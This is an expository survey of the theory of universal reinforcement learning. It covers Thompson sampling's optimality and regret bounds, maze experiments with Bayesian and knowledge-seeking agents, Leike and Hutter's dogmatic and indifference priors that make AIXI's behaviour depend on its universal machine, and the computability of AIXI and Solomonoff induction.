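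Because the agent draws its policies at random, environments that come to agree about its behaviour must also come to agree about each policy it might follow. For any member $\nu$ of the finite set, the agent draws $\nu$ twice in a row with probability at least $w_{\min}^2$. The proof needs two draws because a horizon that begins in the middle of one period runs into the next. If two environments disagreed by $d$ about the optimal policy for $\nu$, they would disagree by at least $w_{\min}^2 d$ about Thompson sampling. Since the disagreement about Thompson sampling tends to zero, $d$ must too.

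Let $\rho$ be the environment the agent has drawn, and choose any $\beta > 0$. Late enough, the values of the relevant policies in $\mu$ and $\rho$ differ by less than $3\beta$, which includes the error from cutting off the horizon. Then

$$V^*_\mu \;<\; V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\rho + 3\beta \;\le\; V^*_\rho + 3\beta \;<\; V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\mu + 6\beta$$

The first step evaluates the truly optimal policy in $\rho$, where by definition it can't beat the optimal policy for $\rho$. The last step evaluates that second policy in $\mu$. So the policy the agent is following is within $6\beta$ of the optimum. The proof bounds the probability of failure by $6\delta$, where $\delta$ can also be as small as one likes. For $\beta = \delta = 0.01$, the gap is below 0.06 with a probability of at least 94%.

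The proof gives no bound on how long this takes. If $w_{\min}$ is 0.05, the environments' predictions about the optimal policies are guaranteed to agree to within 0.02 only once their predictions about Thompson sampling agree to within 0.00005.

The theorem has no condition on the discount function. For example, Thompson sampling is still optimal in mean with the discount weights $1/(k(k+1))$, under which no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. This generality later simplified a result about agents that play games against each other. The 2016 paper leaves open whether Thompson sampling is also weakly optimal. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) describe it as weakly optimal in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, but the 2016 theorem does not establish that.

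Thompson sampling becomes optimal in mean even when it follows the Bayes-optimal policy in 99% of its periods forever, despite Orseau's theorem that Bayesian agents stop exploring too soon. This can happen in a class that contains its own Bayesian mixture as a member. If the mixture starts with a weight of 0.99, its posterior weight stays at 0.99, so Thompson sampling keeps choosing the Bayes-optimal policy that often. The other 1% of periods must therefore supply evidence that a purely Bayesian agent would never have collected, and with that evidence the Bayesian policy also does well.

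### Why the convergence is not almost sure

An example that Leike and colleagues developed with Stuart Armstrong shows that Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. In environment $\nu_\infty$, action $\beta$ at the home state gives a reward of ½. Action $\alpha$ gives no reward and takes the agent to a halfway state. From there, $\beta$ leads straight home without a reward, while a second $\alpha$ adds one more unrewarded step. Environment $\nu_k$ is the same, except that after step $k$ two $\alpha$'s in a row lead to a reward of 1.

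Suppose $\nu_\infty$ is the true environment. After step $k$, environment $\nu_k$ keeps at least its prior weight until the agent tries $\alpha$ twice, so the agent eventually makes such a trial. The trial rules out every $\nu_k$ whose step has passed, but infinitely many others remain, so the agent makes infinitely many trials with probability one. At the halfway state of each trial, the agent is committed to a second $\alpha$, although the best action is to go home. With geometric discounting, it loses at least $(\gamma - \gamma^2)/2$ in value there, which is 0.045 for $\gamma = 0.9$.

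The gap therefore returns to 0.045 infinitely often. This is compatible with optimality in mean because the trials become rarer and the probability of being in one at step $t$ tends to zero. The agent's commitment to a plan makes it test long plans, but also keeps it from abandoning a bad one. Leike and colleagues expected that drawing at every step could give strong optimality under strong assumptions on the discount function. In 2016 it was still unknown whether any randomized policy could be strongly optimal in the class of all computable environments.

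### Recoverable environments and regret

To get from asymptotic optimality to a bound on regret, Leike and colleagues assume that the environment lets the agent make good its mistakes. An environment $\nu$ is recoverable if

$$\sup_\pi \Bigl|\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\nu}_\nu\bigl[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})\bigr] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\nu\bigl[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})\bigr] \Bigr| \to 0 \quad\text{as } t \to \infty$$

The first expectation is the value attainable at step $t$ after following the optimal policy from the start. The second is the value attainable after following some other policy $\pi$ until step $t$ and then switching to the optimal one. The difference has to vanish even for the worst choice of $\pi$.

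In the two-door example, the difference stays at 1 forever. Thompson sampling with equal weights on the two environments is equivalent to the coin toss, so its regret grows linearly even though it is asymptotically optimal.

Recoverability depends on the discount function as well as the environment. Suppose an agent normally gets a reward of 1 per step, and the worst mistake costs 100 steps without reward. With discount factor 0.99, the value just after the mistake is $0.99^{100}$, or 0.37, at every time step. The loss never shrinks, so the environment is not recoverable. The weights $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ make the horizon grow, so the same 100 steps matter less over time. The value after the mistake is about 0.61 at step 10,000 and 0.95 at step one million. Whenever the horizon grows without limit, every partly observable process with finitely many states is recoverable if some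 policy leads from any state to any other.

The regret theorem also requires that the discount weights are positive and never increase, and that the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Without the first two requirements, the agent could neglect steps that have little or no weight but count fully towards regret. If the horizon grows in proportion to age, each exploration phase can use up a fixed share of the agent's life so far. Geometric discounting satisfies all three requirements but makes recoverability very demanding, as the 100-step example shows. The weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ also satisfy them and make recoverability less demanding, with a horizon of about 9,200 steps at step one million for a tolerance of 0.01.

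Under these assumptions, any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret. The agent's expected value approaches the best value attainable from its own history, which by recoverability approaches the best value attainable after any other history. So for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a step $t_0$ after which no competing policy's expected discounted future reward exceeds the agent's by more than $\varepsilon$.

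That is still a statement about discounted rewards. Because the weights never increase, one can write the plain sum of reward differences up to step $m$ as a combination of discounted sums with nonnegative coefficients. This gives

$$\frac{R_m}{m} \;\le\; \varepsilon + \frac{t_0}{m} + \frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{H_m(\varepsilon)}{m}$$

where $R_m$ is the regret after $m$ steps. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $t_0$ were 10,000, the bound on regret per step under the weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ would be about 0.029 after a million steps and 0.011 after 100 million. It approaches $\varepsilon$, which can be any positive number. The theorem doesn't say how large $t_0$ is.

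Thompson sampling meets the theorem's condition on the policy, so it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class. The policy that is optimal for the true environment under discounting also has sublinear regret if that environment is recoverable. It had linear regret in the earlier example, where the choice between reward now and reward later was permanent. The converse of the theorem is false. The earlier agent that pulls the worse of two levers only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a regret of just 10 after a million steps, but it is not optimal in mean.

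The 2017 summary *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, by Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, concludes that every countable class of recoverable environments is learnable. It also points out that neither guarantee depends on what happens in any finite initial period, so an agent that satisfies both can be arbitrarily lazy at the start. In environments that are not recoverable, an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore even the traps, since one could contain a hidden treasure.

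### What each agent explores

BayesExp explores whatever is uncertain, including parts of the environment that the agent already knows to be unrewarding. Thompson sampling tries only policies that are optimal for some candidate environment. Leike and colleagues think an agent doesn't need to explore everything to obtain reward, but Thompson sampling also has drawbacks.

In an example from the 2016 paper, one lever gives a reward slightly below 1, and exactly one of $n$ others gives 1 while the rest give nothing. Suppose the safe lever gives 0.99, $n$ is 1,000, the discount factor is 0.9, and Thompson sampling follows each sampled policy for 22 steps. The Bayes-optimal agent stays with the safe lever and gets 0.01 less per step than the best lever would give. Thompson sampling tries about 500 of the other levers on average before it finds the best one, which takes about 11,000 steps without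 reward. Its total reward catches up with the Bayes-optimal agent's after about 1.1 million steps.

If another lever paid nothing but displayed the number of the best one, a single pull would save nearly all of those 11,000 steps. Thompson sampling would never pull it, because it follows policies that are optimal for a candidate environment, and an agent that knows its environment has no reason to look up the answer. Leike and colleagues credit Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári with showing that both Thompson sampling and optimism have this flaw, in a bandit problem where the most efficient exploration uses actions the agent already knows to be suboptimal. The flaw had gone unnoticed because it doesn't arise in the standard theoretical settings.

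*Exploration Potential* (2016) proposes a measure of exploration that takes reward into account. It is roughly how wrong the agent expects its estimates of the values of optimal policies to be. Uncertainty that can't affect any of these values doesn't count. The measure is on the same scale as reward, whereas information gain is in bits.

### Trying the agents in a maze

Aslanides and colleagues compared several of these agents in small simulated mazes. The standard maze was a 10 × 10 grid of tiles with one reward dispenser, which looked like an empty tile. At each step on the dispenser, the agent received 100 points with probability 0.75. It lost 1 point for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. The agent saw only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls. Each result is an average over 50 runs, with a discount factor of 0.99.

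The agents could not use a universal prior, because even a list of all 6 × 6 grids with two types of tile would have about $7 \times 10^{10}$ entries. In one of the two models used instead, the agent knew the maze and was uncertain only about which of the 100 tiles held the dispenser. In the other, it had separate beliefs about each tile and also had to learn the layout.

The knowledge-seeking agents behaved much as the theory predicts. When the maze contained a tile that emitted random percepts, the entropy-seeking agents stayed there. In one run with the tile-by-tile model, the information-seeking agent found the dispenser at about step 36, moved on, and had explored over 90% of the maze by step 440. With the simpler model, the dispenser was the only remaining source of randomness, so the entropy-seeking agents stayed on it. In Aslanides's 2016 thesis, these agents earned considerably more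 reward than the Bayesian agent, even though earning reward was the Bayesian agent's goal. Aslanides had no good explanation for the Bayesian agent's low score.

Thompson sampling did worse than the Bayesian agent, although only Thompson sampling is guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal. None of the 50 Thompson sampling runs in the thesis found the dispenser within the first 50 steps. This was partly because the agent committed to one hypothesis. It walked to the tile it had sampled and waited there until the period ended, while the Bayesian agent kept moving through unvisited tiles. Thompson sampling did beat Q-learning with occasional random actions, a standard method.

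A third agent chose the best actions under the simplest hypothesis that fitted its history, with tiles near the start counting as simple. It beat the Bayesian agent when the dispenser always gave a reward, but failed when rewards were random, presumably because a step without reward does not rule out a dispenser. The 2017 paper and the thesis differ on the tile-by-tile model. The paper reports that the Bayesian agent did significantly better with this model because it explored more. The thesis reports that the agent's average reward was lower with it, because the agent kept leaving the only dispenser to look for others.

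All of these agents planned with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of an action from simulated futures. They used 600 simulations per decision and looked six steps ahead. Even without walls, only 28 of the 100 tiles are within six steps of the starting corner. When Thompson sampling drew a hypothesis that put the dispenser farther away, its simulated futures contained no reward to walk towards. Giving the agents equal numbers of simulations also put Thompson sampling at a disadvantage, because it plans with one environment at a time and so needs less computation per simulation. When both agents had 100 milliseconds per action and looked ten steps ahead, the gap between them narrowed.

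With a discount factor of 0.99, the next six steps carry about 6% of the discount weight, and the horizon for a tolerance of 0.01 is 459 steps. The Thompson sampling agent in the maze therefore neither followed optimal policies nor kept to each policy for an effective horizon, so its low score doesn't count against the 2016 theorem. The short planning horizon also affects the results that seem to confirm the theory. In a 20 × 20 maze, the Bayesian agent settled for an inferior dispenser and never found the best one, as Orseau's theorem would lead one to expect. But an agent that plans only a few steps ahead might have done the same even with a perfect exploration policy. The paper also describes BayesExp but reports no experiments with it.

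## 2015: how much depends on the choice of prior

AIXI weights each environment by the length of its program on a universal Turing machine, and there are infinitely many such machines. In 2009 Hutter expected the choice of machine to make essentially no difference. In 2015 he and Leike published *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, whose results they describe as entirely negative. They showed that for any computable policy, even a very bad one, some machine makes AIXI imitate it. They also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so although AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever the weights, this doesn't distinguish it from any other policy.

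### Every policy is Pareto optimal

In a small class, Pareto optimality does exclude some policies, because another policy can do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the lever example, the left lever always gives reward ½, and the right one gives 0 in environment A and 1 in environment B. With discount factor 0.9, a sensible policy that pulls the right lever once and then keeps to the better lever has value 0.45 in A and 1 in B. A perverse policy that pulls the right lever once and then keeps to the worse lever has value 0 in A and 0.55 in B, so the sensible policy does better in both.

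In an added environment, C, the first pull gives 0 whichever lever the agent chooses. Every reward from the second pull on is 1 if that pull is on the right lever and 0 if it is on the left. After a first reward of 0, the perverse policy pulls the right lever again, so its value in C is 0.9. The sensible policy switches to the left lever, as it would in A, and gets 0. The sensible policy no longer dominates the perverse policy, because it does worse in C.

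The proof for the class of all computable environments constructs an environment like C for any pair of policies. Suppose policy $\sigma$ did at least as well as policy $\pi$ everywhere and better somewhere. Then both policies can produce some history of $k-1$ steps after which they act differently, with some discount weight remaining. The new environment replays the percepts of that history and then gives reward 1 forever if the action at step $k$ is the one $\pi$ chooses, and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment $\pi$ beats $\sigma$ by $\Gamma_k/\Gamma_1$, the share of the discount weight that falls on step $k$ and later, which contradicts the assumption that $\sigma$ does at least as well everywhere.

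The environment is computable even if neither policy is, because its program only has to store $k-1$ percepts and one action. It works like the two-door example, except that the doors appear only after a particular history. The environment needs only finitely many states, so Pareto optimality is also trivial in much smaller classes that contain environments of this kind. Leike later extended the proof to policies that randomize.

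For the class of all computable environments, even an agent that always pulls the same lever is Pareto optimal, and the self-optimizing theorem doesn't apply. Papers still list Pareto optimality among AIXI's merits. For example, *Quantum AIXI* (2025), which adapts the agent to quantum information theory, describes the classical version as Pareto optimal and self-optimizing in Hutter's sense. Balanced Pareto optimality does separate good policies from bad ones, but it uses a weighted average, so the result depends heavily on the weights.

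### Why the machine matters little in prediction

For prediction, the choice of universal machine is usually thought to matter little, because any universal machine can run another's programs with a compiler, a fixed piece of code, in front of them. Switching machines therefore lengthens every program by at most the length of the compiler, and the two priors stay within constant factors of each other. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in algorithmic information theory accordingly treat the choice as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

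Suppose a sequence has a 20-bit program on one machine, and the compiler for a second machine takes 100 bits. Moving to the second machine then raises the limit on the number of badly wrong forecasts from 20 to 120.

The constant can still be enormous. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) points out that the error bound on any particular sequence is finite for every universal machine, but a poor choice of machine can make it arbitrarily large. If the compiler is a million bits long, the bound allows the predictor to get all of the first million bits of the sequence wrong.

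Nobody knew of a similar theorem for AIXI. Leike and Hutter showed that there can't be one.

### The dogmatic prior

Their main construction starts from any computable deterministic policy $\pi$, which plays the part of a dogma. For every environment $\nu$ in the class, make a copy that behaves exactly like $\nu$ as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do. From the agent's first departure onwards, the copy gives reward 0 forever. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture and $\rho$ the mixture of all the copies, each with the weight of its original. The dogmatic prior is

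$$\xi' = \varepsilon\,\xi + (1-\varepsilon)\,\rho$$

Every environment keeps at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its old weight, so $\xi'$ is still a universal prior. It corresponds to a universal machine on which the copies have the short programs.

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and the agent has so far done everything $\pi$ would do. Under the ordinary mixture, $\pi$ can expect a value of 0.1 from here on. Obeying is worth 0.1 in the copies as well, since they behave like their originals while the agent obeys, so its value under $\xi'$ is 0.1. Departing is worth 0 in the copies, which have 99% of the weight, and at most 1 in the originals. Its value is therefore at most

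$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0 = 0.01$$

So AIXI obeys, and it would do so even if every ordinary environment paid the maximum reward after a departure.

More experience does not change this. While the agent obeys, each copy gives the observed percepts the same probability as its original does, so the ratio between their weights is still 99 to 1 after a million steps. If the agent departed once and received a reward above 0, that would eliminate all the copies and leave it with the beliefs of an ordinary AIXI. But under its current weights, the agent expects far less reward from departing than from obeying, so it never departs.

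The theorem requires the expected value of $\pi$ under the ordinary mixture to stay above $\varepsilon$. Once it falls below that level, the agent has little to lose by departing from $\pi$ and may do so, but it won't necessarily. In the example, if the best prospects after a departure were worth 0.5 in the ordinary environments, departing would be worth 0.005, and the agent would keep obeying as long as obeying was worth more than that.

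Leike and Hutter show how such priors affect AIXI in familiar tasks. In a prediction task with a reward of 1 for each correct bit, a dogmatic policy that gets only every third bit right earns an average of ⅓ per step. This is well above $\varepsilon$, so AIXI keeps following the policy and does worse than random guessing. AIXI can also get stuck on any slot machine that sometimes pays out, or in any loop of a Markov decision process that keeps yielding some reward.

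The trick fails against a very short-sighted agent in the prediction task. If only the next reward counts, the agent gains almost nothing by obeying when it has learned to expect that obedience will produce a wrong guess, and it has no later reward to protect. The trick also fails for ergodic Markov decision processes when the horizon grows without limit. The self-optimizing theorem applies there, and the class does not include the copies, with their permanent zero reward.

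With a small enough $\varepsilon$, AIXI follows $\pi$ for any chosen number of steps. There are only finitely many histories of a given length, and $\pi$ has a positive expected value after each of them, so some $\varepsilon$ lies below all these values. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that follows $\pi$ for 459 steps has a value within 0.01 of the value of $\pi$ in every environment. So for any computable policy, some version of AIXI performs almost exactly as well as that policy. Orseau proved that a Bayesian agent eventually stops exploring in some environment, and under a dogmatic prior the agent may not explore at all.

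(The 2015 paper uses slightly different weights and a single copy of the whole mixture. Making a copy of each environment is Leike's later version, which also covers classes that do not contain their own mixture.)

The dogmatic prior distorts prediction only mildly. It never falls below a hundredth of the ordinary mixture, and a factor of 100 is a little under seven bits. A predictor with a prior this close to the ordinary one would make at most seven additional bad forecasts over its lifetime. AIXI with the dogmatic prior also predicts well what actually happens to it, because on-policy convergence holds for every universal prior. It is wrong only about the consequences of actions it never takes, and its percepts give it no evidence about those consequences.

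A predictor sees the next bit whatever it has forecast, so a false hypothesis that starts with too much weight soon loses it. But for an agent, the hypothesis can keep that weight forever if acting on it means avoiding every situation in which its predictions would be wrong.

### The indifference prior and the Gödel prior

The indifference prior works against an agent with a finite lifetime, whose discount function gives no weight to anything after step $m$. Suppose the two actions are 0 and 1. The new machine reads $m$ extra bits at the start of every program. If the $k$-th extra bit is 1, the machine swaps the two actions at step $k$ before passing the agent's choice to the rest of the program.

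For a lifetime of one step and two levers, every program on the ordinary machine therefore has two versions of equal length on the new one, one with the levers as they were and one with the levers swapped. Swapping the levers swaps their rewards, so both levers have the same expected reward. For a lifetime of $m$ steps there are $2^m$ versions, one for each pattern of swaps. Because every pattern is equally likely, finding out whether the levers were swapped at step 1 tells the agent nothing about whether they are swapped at step 2. Under this prior, the percepts are then independent of the actions, so all policies are optimal and AIXI's actions depend only on how it breaks ties.

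Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural because it has no program of $m$ bits or fewer and stops working if the agent's lifetime is longer than $m$. The dogmatic prior has neither of these features.

In his thesis, Leike added the Gödel prior, which targets AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant of AIXI. AIXItl searches all proofs up to some length for programs that provably never overestimate the value of their own policy. At each step it runs these programs for a limited time and takes the action output by the one with the highest value estimate.

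Leike's machine works like an ordinary one, but at every step it also spends some time searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If it found one, it would output a claimed value of 2, although no value can exceed 1. If arithmetic is consistent, this never happens, so the machine computes exactly what the ordinary one computes. But a proof that some program never overstates its value would also prove that the search never succeeds, and hence that arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. AIXItl therefore never verifies a single program, however much time and proof length it has, and takes no actions. The change does not affect AIXI, because AIXI's prior depends only on what the machine outputs.

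### Intelligence as value under a prior

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of a policy is its value at the start of its life, averaged over all environments with the weights of a universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu = V^\pi_\xi$$

The second equality is the averaging property that Hutter used in his Pareto proof, so Legg–Hutter intelligence equals value under the chosen prior. The Bayesian policy for that prior scores highest, and a policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when it achieves this score. AIXI is the most intelligent agent by this measure when the measure uses AIXI's own prior.

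The ranking of policies can change with the weights. In the lever example, giving A and B equal weights raises the score of trying the right lever once from 0.48 to 0.725, while never trying it still scores 0.5.

No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because the class contains an environment that always gives reward 1 and another that always gives 0. A counterpart of AIXI that minimizes expected reward gets the lowest possible score. Scoring that low is as hard as getting the highest possible score, since replacing each reward $r$ by $1-r$ turns one problem into the other. No computable policy achieves either the lowest or the highest possible score.

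A computable policy can still come close to the minimum score, which is enough for the argument against AIXI. Suppose we measure intelligence with a prior $\xi$ and a discount factor of 0.99. A finite table can list what the reward minimizer for $\xi$ does in its first 459 steps. With two possible percepts, the table has about $10^{138}$ entries, but a program can still follow it. A dogmatic prior can then make AIXI obey this program for 459 steps. With that prior, AIXI acts exactly like the reward minimizer for long enough that its score under $\xi$ is within 0.01 of the minimum. Leike and Hutter call this corollary "Some AIXIs are Stupid".

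One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the prior used to score it. If AIXI's first action is $\alpha$, the new prior can put 99.9% of its weight on an environment where $\alpha$ leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every deterministic policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999. In the same way, any computable policy, even one that does nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the maximum score under some universal prior.

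### Natural machines and the price in bits

One could object that nobody would build AIXI on such a machine, and that these results only show the need for a "natural" one. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural and hope that the examples will help the search. So far nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Markus Müller published an attempt in 2010 that Leike and Hutter describe as remarkable but unsuccessful. He let universal machines simulate one another at random, with probabilities that depended on the lengths of the compilers between them. A stable distribution for this process would have given every machine a weight that depended on no arbitrary choice, but none exists.

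Averaging over all universal machines doesn't remove the choice either. Young studies a predictor that does this, with a weight for each machine, and proves that the priors obtainable in this way are exactly the priors of single universal machines. In one direction this is easy to see, because an average of priors that each cover the whole class also covers the whole class. For the other direction, take any universal prior $\xi$ and any such average $c$. The average is itself one of the predictors to which $\xi$ gives positive weight, so for some small $\delta$ one can write

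$$\xi = (1-\delta)\,\xi^* + \delta\,c$$

where $\xi^*$ is again universal. This makes $\xi$ an average over all the machines, with most of the weight on one of them. Young takes the theorem as a partial answer to Hutter's question about natural machines, since it means that no useful subclass of machines can come from averaging with arbitrary weights. The theorem is about prediction, but nothing in the proof seems specific to it. If it carries over to environments, one can also obtain every dogmatic prior by averaging over all machines.

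A more modest proposal is to accept any machine close enough to some agreed reference machine $U$, meaning that there are short compilers in both directions. Neither machine would then have a very short program for something very complicated on the other. Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on the compiler lengths for their own constructions. In the table, $K$ is the length of the shortest program on $U$, and the entries in the last column hold up to a constant.

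| Machine | Bits to run $U$ on it | Bits to run it on $U$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indifference, lifetime $m$ | $m$ | $K(U) + K(m)$ |
| Dogmatic, with policy $\pi$ and tolerance $\varepsilon$ | $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, rounded up | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon)$ |

For a lifetime of 1,000 steps, the indifference prior adds up to 1,000 bits to the compiler, so a limit on compiler length could plausibly exclude it. The dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ adds seven. In the other direction, a simple dogma such as "always pull the left lever" adds only the few bits needed to write it down. Compilers between ordinary programming languages are far longer than seven bits, so a limit strict enough to exclude the dogmatic prior would exclude nearly everything else.

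Enforcing a worse dogma takes surprisingly few extra bits. Making AIXI obey a policy with an expected value of just over 0.1 takes four bits, and 20 bits are enough for a value of just over one millionth. Leike and Hutter themselves object that the proposal still requires someone to choose the reference machine.

### Optimal by one's own prior

One can also accept that everything depends on the prior and deny that this is a problem. An agent that is 99% sure that any departure from a policy will lead to permanent ruin is right to follow that policy. If there is an error, it is in the agent's belief rather than in decision theory. Orseau took a similar view of Bayesian agents that stop exploring.

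This position is stronger than it may look, because the dogma is true in part of the class. Each copy is a possible environment, and no policy does better than $\pi$ in it. In the worked example, the dogmatic agent has a value of 0.1 in the copy, while an agent that departs from $\pi$ at once to explore gets 0. Before the first departure, the data cannot favour either the copies or the originals. An argument that the dogmatic prior is unreasonable therefore needs grounds other than the agent's experience, which leads back to the search for natural machines.

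But on this view, we learn very little about how well an agent performs from knowing that it is optimal. Every computable policy is almost optimal for some universal prior, so if we know that an agent is Bayes-optimal but don't know its prior, we have no guarantee about its first 1,000 steps. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, although it may still serve as a gold standard. Using it as a gold standard seems right to the extent that people can give reasons for a particular prior.

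Agents with extra exploration depend less on the prior. Thompson sampling with the dogmatic prior above draws an ordinary environment in about one period out of a hundred, so it eventually departs from the prescribed policy, and the first reward above 0 after that rules out the copies. If the true environment is one of the copies, the agent still departs and gets no reward from then on.

### How researchers use these notions now

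The intelligence score is still in use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose co-authors include Legg, Hutter and Orseau, uses it to put artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI) on a common scale. AGI is a system at roughly the level of the median human, ASI outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything, and AIXI is the upper end of the scale. The report uses the score only informally and warns readers not to take it literally. For the exact definition of AIXI, the formal theory and its open problems, it refers to a 2024 textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt.

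That caution is appropriate, because under a suitable prior a thermostat could outscore any system they would call superintelligent. Broad agreement on which tasks matter may be enough for their purpose.

They call AIXI optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, although other agents can do better in particular environments. They also write that AIXI solves the trade-off between exploration and exploitation implicitly, since an action that yields useful information has a high expected reward. Given the 2015 results, this too is true only relative to the prior, because AIXI with a dogmatic prior solves the trade-off by never exploring.

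Genewein and colleagues mention the usual view that the choice of universal machine is irrelevant in the limit, but concede that it may matter in practice. Some critics think that an average over all computable environments is the wrong measure for systems that are supposed to be useful in our world. Limiting the class to tasks of human interest would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, so Genewein and colleagues suggest that a different universal machine could instead give such tasks more weight without excluding any others.

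In some newer theory, the prior also affects how agents treat each other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. A world with similar agents has a shorter description than one with dissimilar agents, so the prior gives it more weight. An agent's own choice then becomes evidence about what the others will do. How much more weight such a world gets presumably depends on the machine used to define the prior.

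Genewein and colleagues suggest remedying a badly chosen machine by collecting as much data as possible from sources of interest and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. Young's predictor idealizes this approach by shifting its weights towards the machines that fit a dataset. Such training can correct a prior only if the data include what happens after the actions in question. If every record came from an agent that obeyed the dogma, the weights of the copies and the originals would still be 99 to 1.

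## 2015–2018: how incomputable the agents are

AIXI, BayesExp and Thompson sampling over all computable environments are incomputable, but a program might still approach their choices by revising its guesses. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argued that any ideal of a perfect agent must be at least approximable in this way to be useful for guiding practical research. They then worked out which agents meet this requirement.

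### A scale for incomputable problems

The halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops, is the standard example of a problem that no program can solve. One can run the given program and answer "yes" if it stops, but this gives no answer if it runs forever. One can instead guess "no" at the start and change the guess to "yes" if the program stops. This guess changes at most once and always ends up right, but there is no way in general to tell whether a "no" is final.

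The arithmetical hierarchy sorts problems by how incomputable they are. Computable problems are at the bottom. A problem is in $\Sigma_1$ if a program can confirm every "yes", as with halting, and in $\Pi_1$ if a program can confirm every "no". It is limit computable, or in $\Delta_2$, if a program's guesses always settle on the right answer.

Whether a program stops on every input is a harder question. It has the form "for every input there is a number of steps after which the program has stopped", so it is in $\Pi_2$, and no program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer in every case. In general, $\Sigma_n$ questions have $n$ alternating quantifiers starting with "there is", $\Pi_n$ questions have $n$ starting with "for every", and $\Delta_n$ contains the problems in both classes. A machine with a halting oracle, a device that solves the halting problem, could solve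 every limit computable problem but not every problem higher in the hierarchy.

The same terms apply to numbers. A number is semicomputable from below if a program can produce increasing lower bounds that converge to it, even if the program doesn't show how close they are. It is limit computable if a program can produce estimates that converge to it, even if they move both up and down.

### Solomonoff's predictor

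Solomonoff's prior $\xi(x)$, the probability that a random program's output starts with $x$, is semicomputable from below because we can run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-\ell}$ to a total whenever a program of $\ell$ bits has printed $x$.

The prior $\xi$ is not computable. If it were, one could compute the sequence whose next bit is 0 whenever the forecast for 1 exceeds ½, and 1 otherwise. Each bit would at least halve the probability that $\xi$ assigns to the sequence so far, so this probability would be at most $2^{-t}$ after $t$ bits. But by dominance, it can never fall below the weight of the program that computes the sequence. If that weight were $2^{-1000}$, the contradiction would come by bit 1,001.

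Forecasts are harder to calculate than the prior because a forecast is a ratio, $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$, and the estimates of both numbers rise as more programs are run. Suppose the estimates are 0.10 and 0.20, so the forecast is ½. If a program with weight 0.05 then prints $x$ followed by 0, the forecast drops to 0.4. If another with the same weight prints $x$ followed by 1, it returns to ½. The estimated forecast can move in both directions, but it converges to the true value, so the forecast is limit computable.

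The predictor's forecast is not semicomputable from below. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, give a short proof by Tom Sterkenburg. If the forecast were semicomputable from below, one could build a sequence by repeatedly searching for an extension after which the forecast for 0 provably exceeds ½, and then adding a 1. The search always succeeds, because the forecast for 0 exceeds ½ after enough 0s. The resulting sequence is computable, so the predictor must learn it. But the predictor gives each of the infinitely many added 1s a probability below ½, which is a contradiction.

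| Version of the prior | Prior: upper bound | Prior: lower bound | Forecast: upper bound | Forecast: lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | $\Sigma_1$ | not computable | $\Delta_2$ | not $\Sigma_1$ or $\Pi_1$ |
| Rescaled to add up to one | $\Delta_2$ | not $\Sigma_1$ or $\Pi_1$ | $\Delta_2$ | not $\Sigma_1$ or $\Pi_1$ |
| Without programs that stop printing | $\Pi_2$ | not $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_3$ | not $\Sigma_2$ or $\Pi_2$ |

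The lower bounds in the last row have been proved only for certain universal machines. Excluding the programs that stop printing makes the predictions harder to compute, because whether a program prints forever is a $\Pi_2$ question. Rescaling avoids that question and predicts just as well.

### Exact ties

An agent has to choose actions as well as make forecasts, and choosing can be hard even in a known, computable environment. Suppose action $\alpha$ gives a reward of 1 with probability ½. Action $\beta$ gives the same reward with probability ½ + $2^{-k}$ if a certain program stops after exactly $k$ steps, and with probability ½ if the program never stops. The agent learns which program from an earlier observation. It cares only about the next reward and takes $\alpha$ in a tie.

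Running the program for 20 steps gives the value of $\beta$ to within a millionth, and running it longer gives a more accurate value. But $\beta$ is the right choice if and only if the program eventually stops, so an agent that always chose correctly would solve the halting problem. Accurate enough estimates will eventually show that two values differ if they do, but no estimate, however accurate, can confirm that they are equal.

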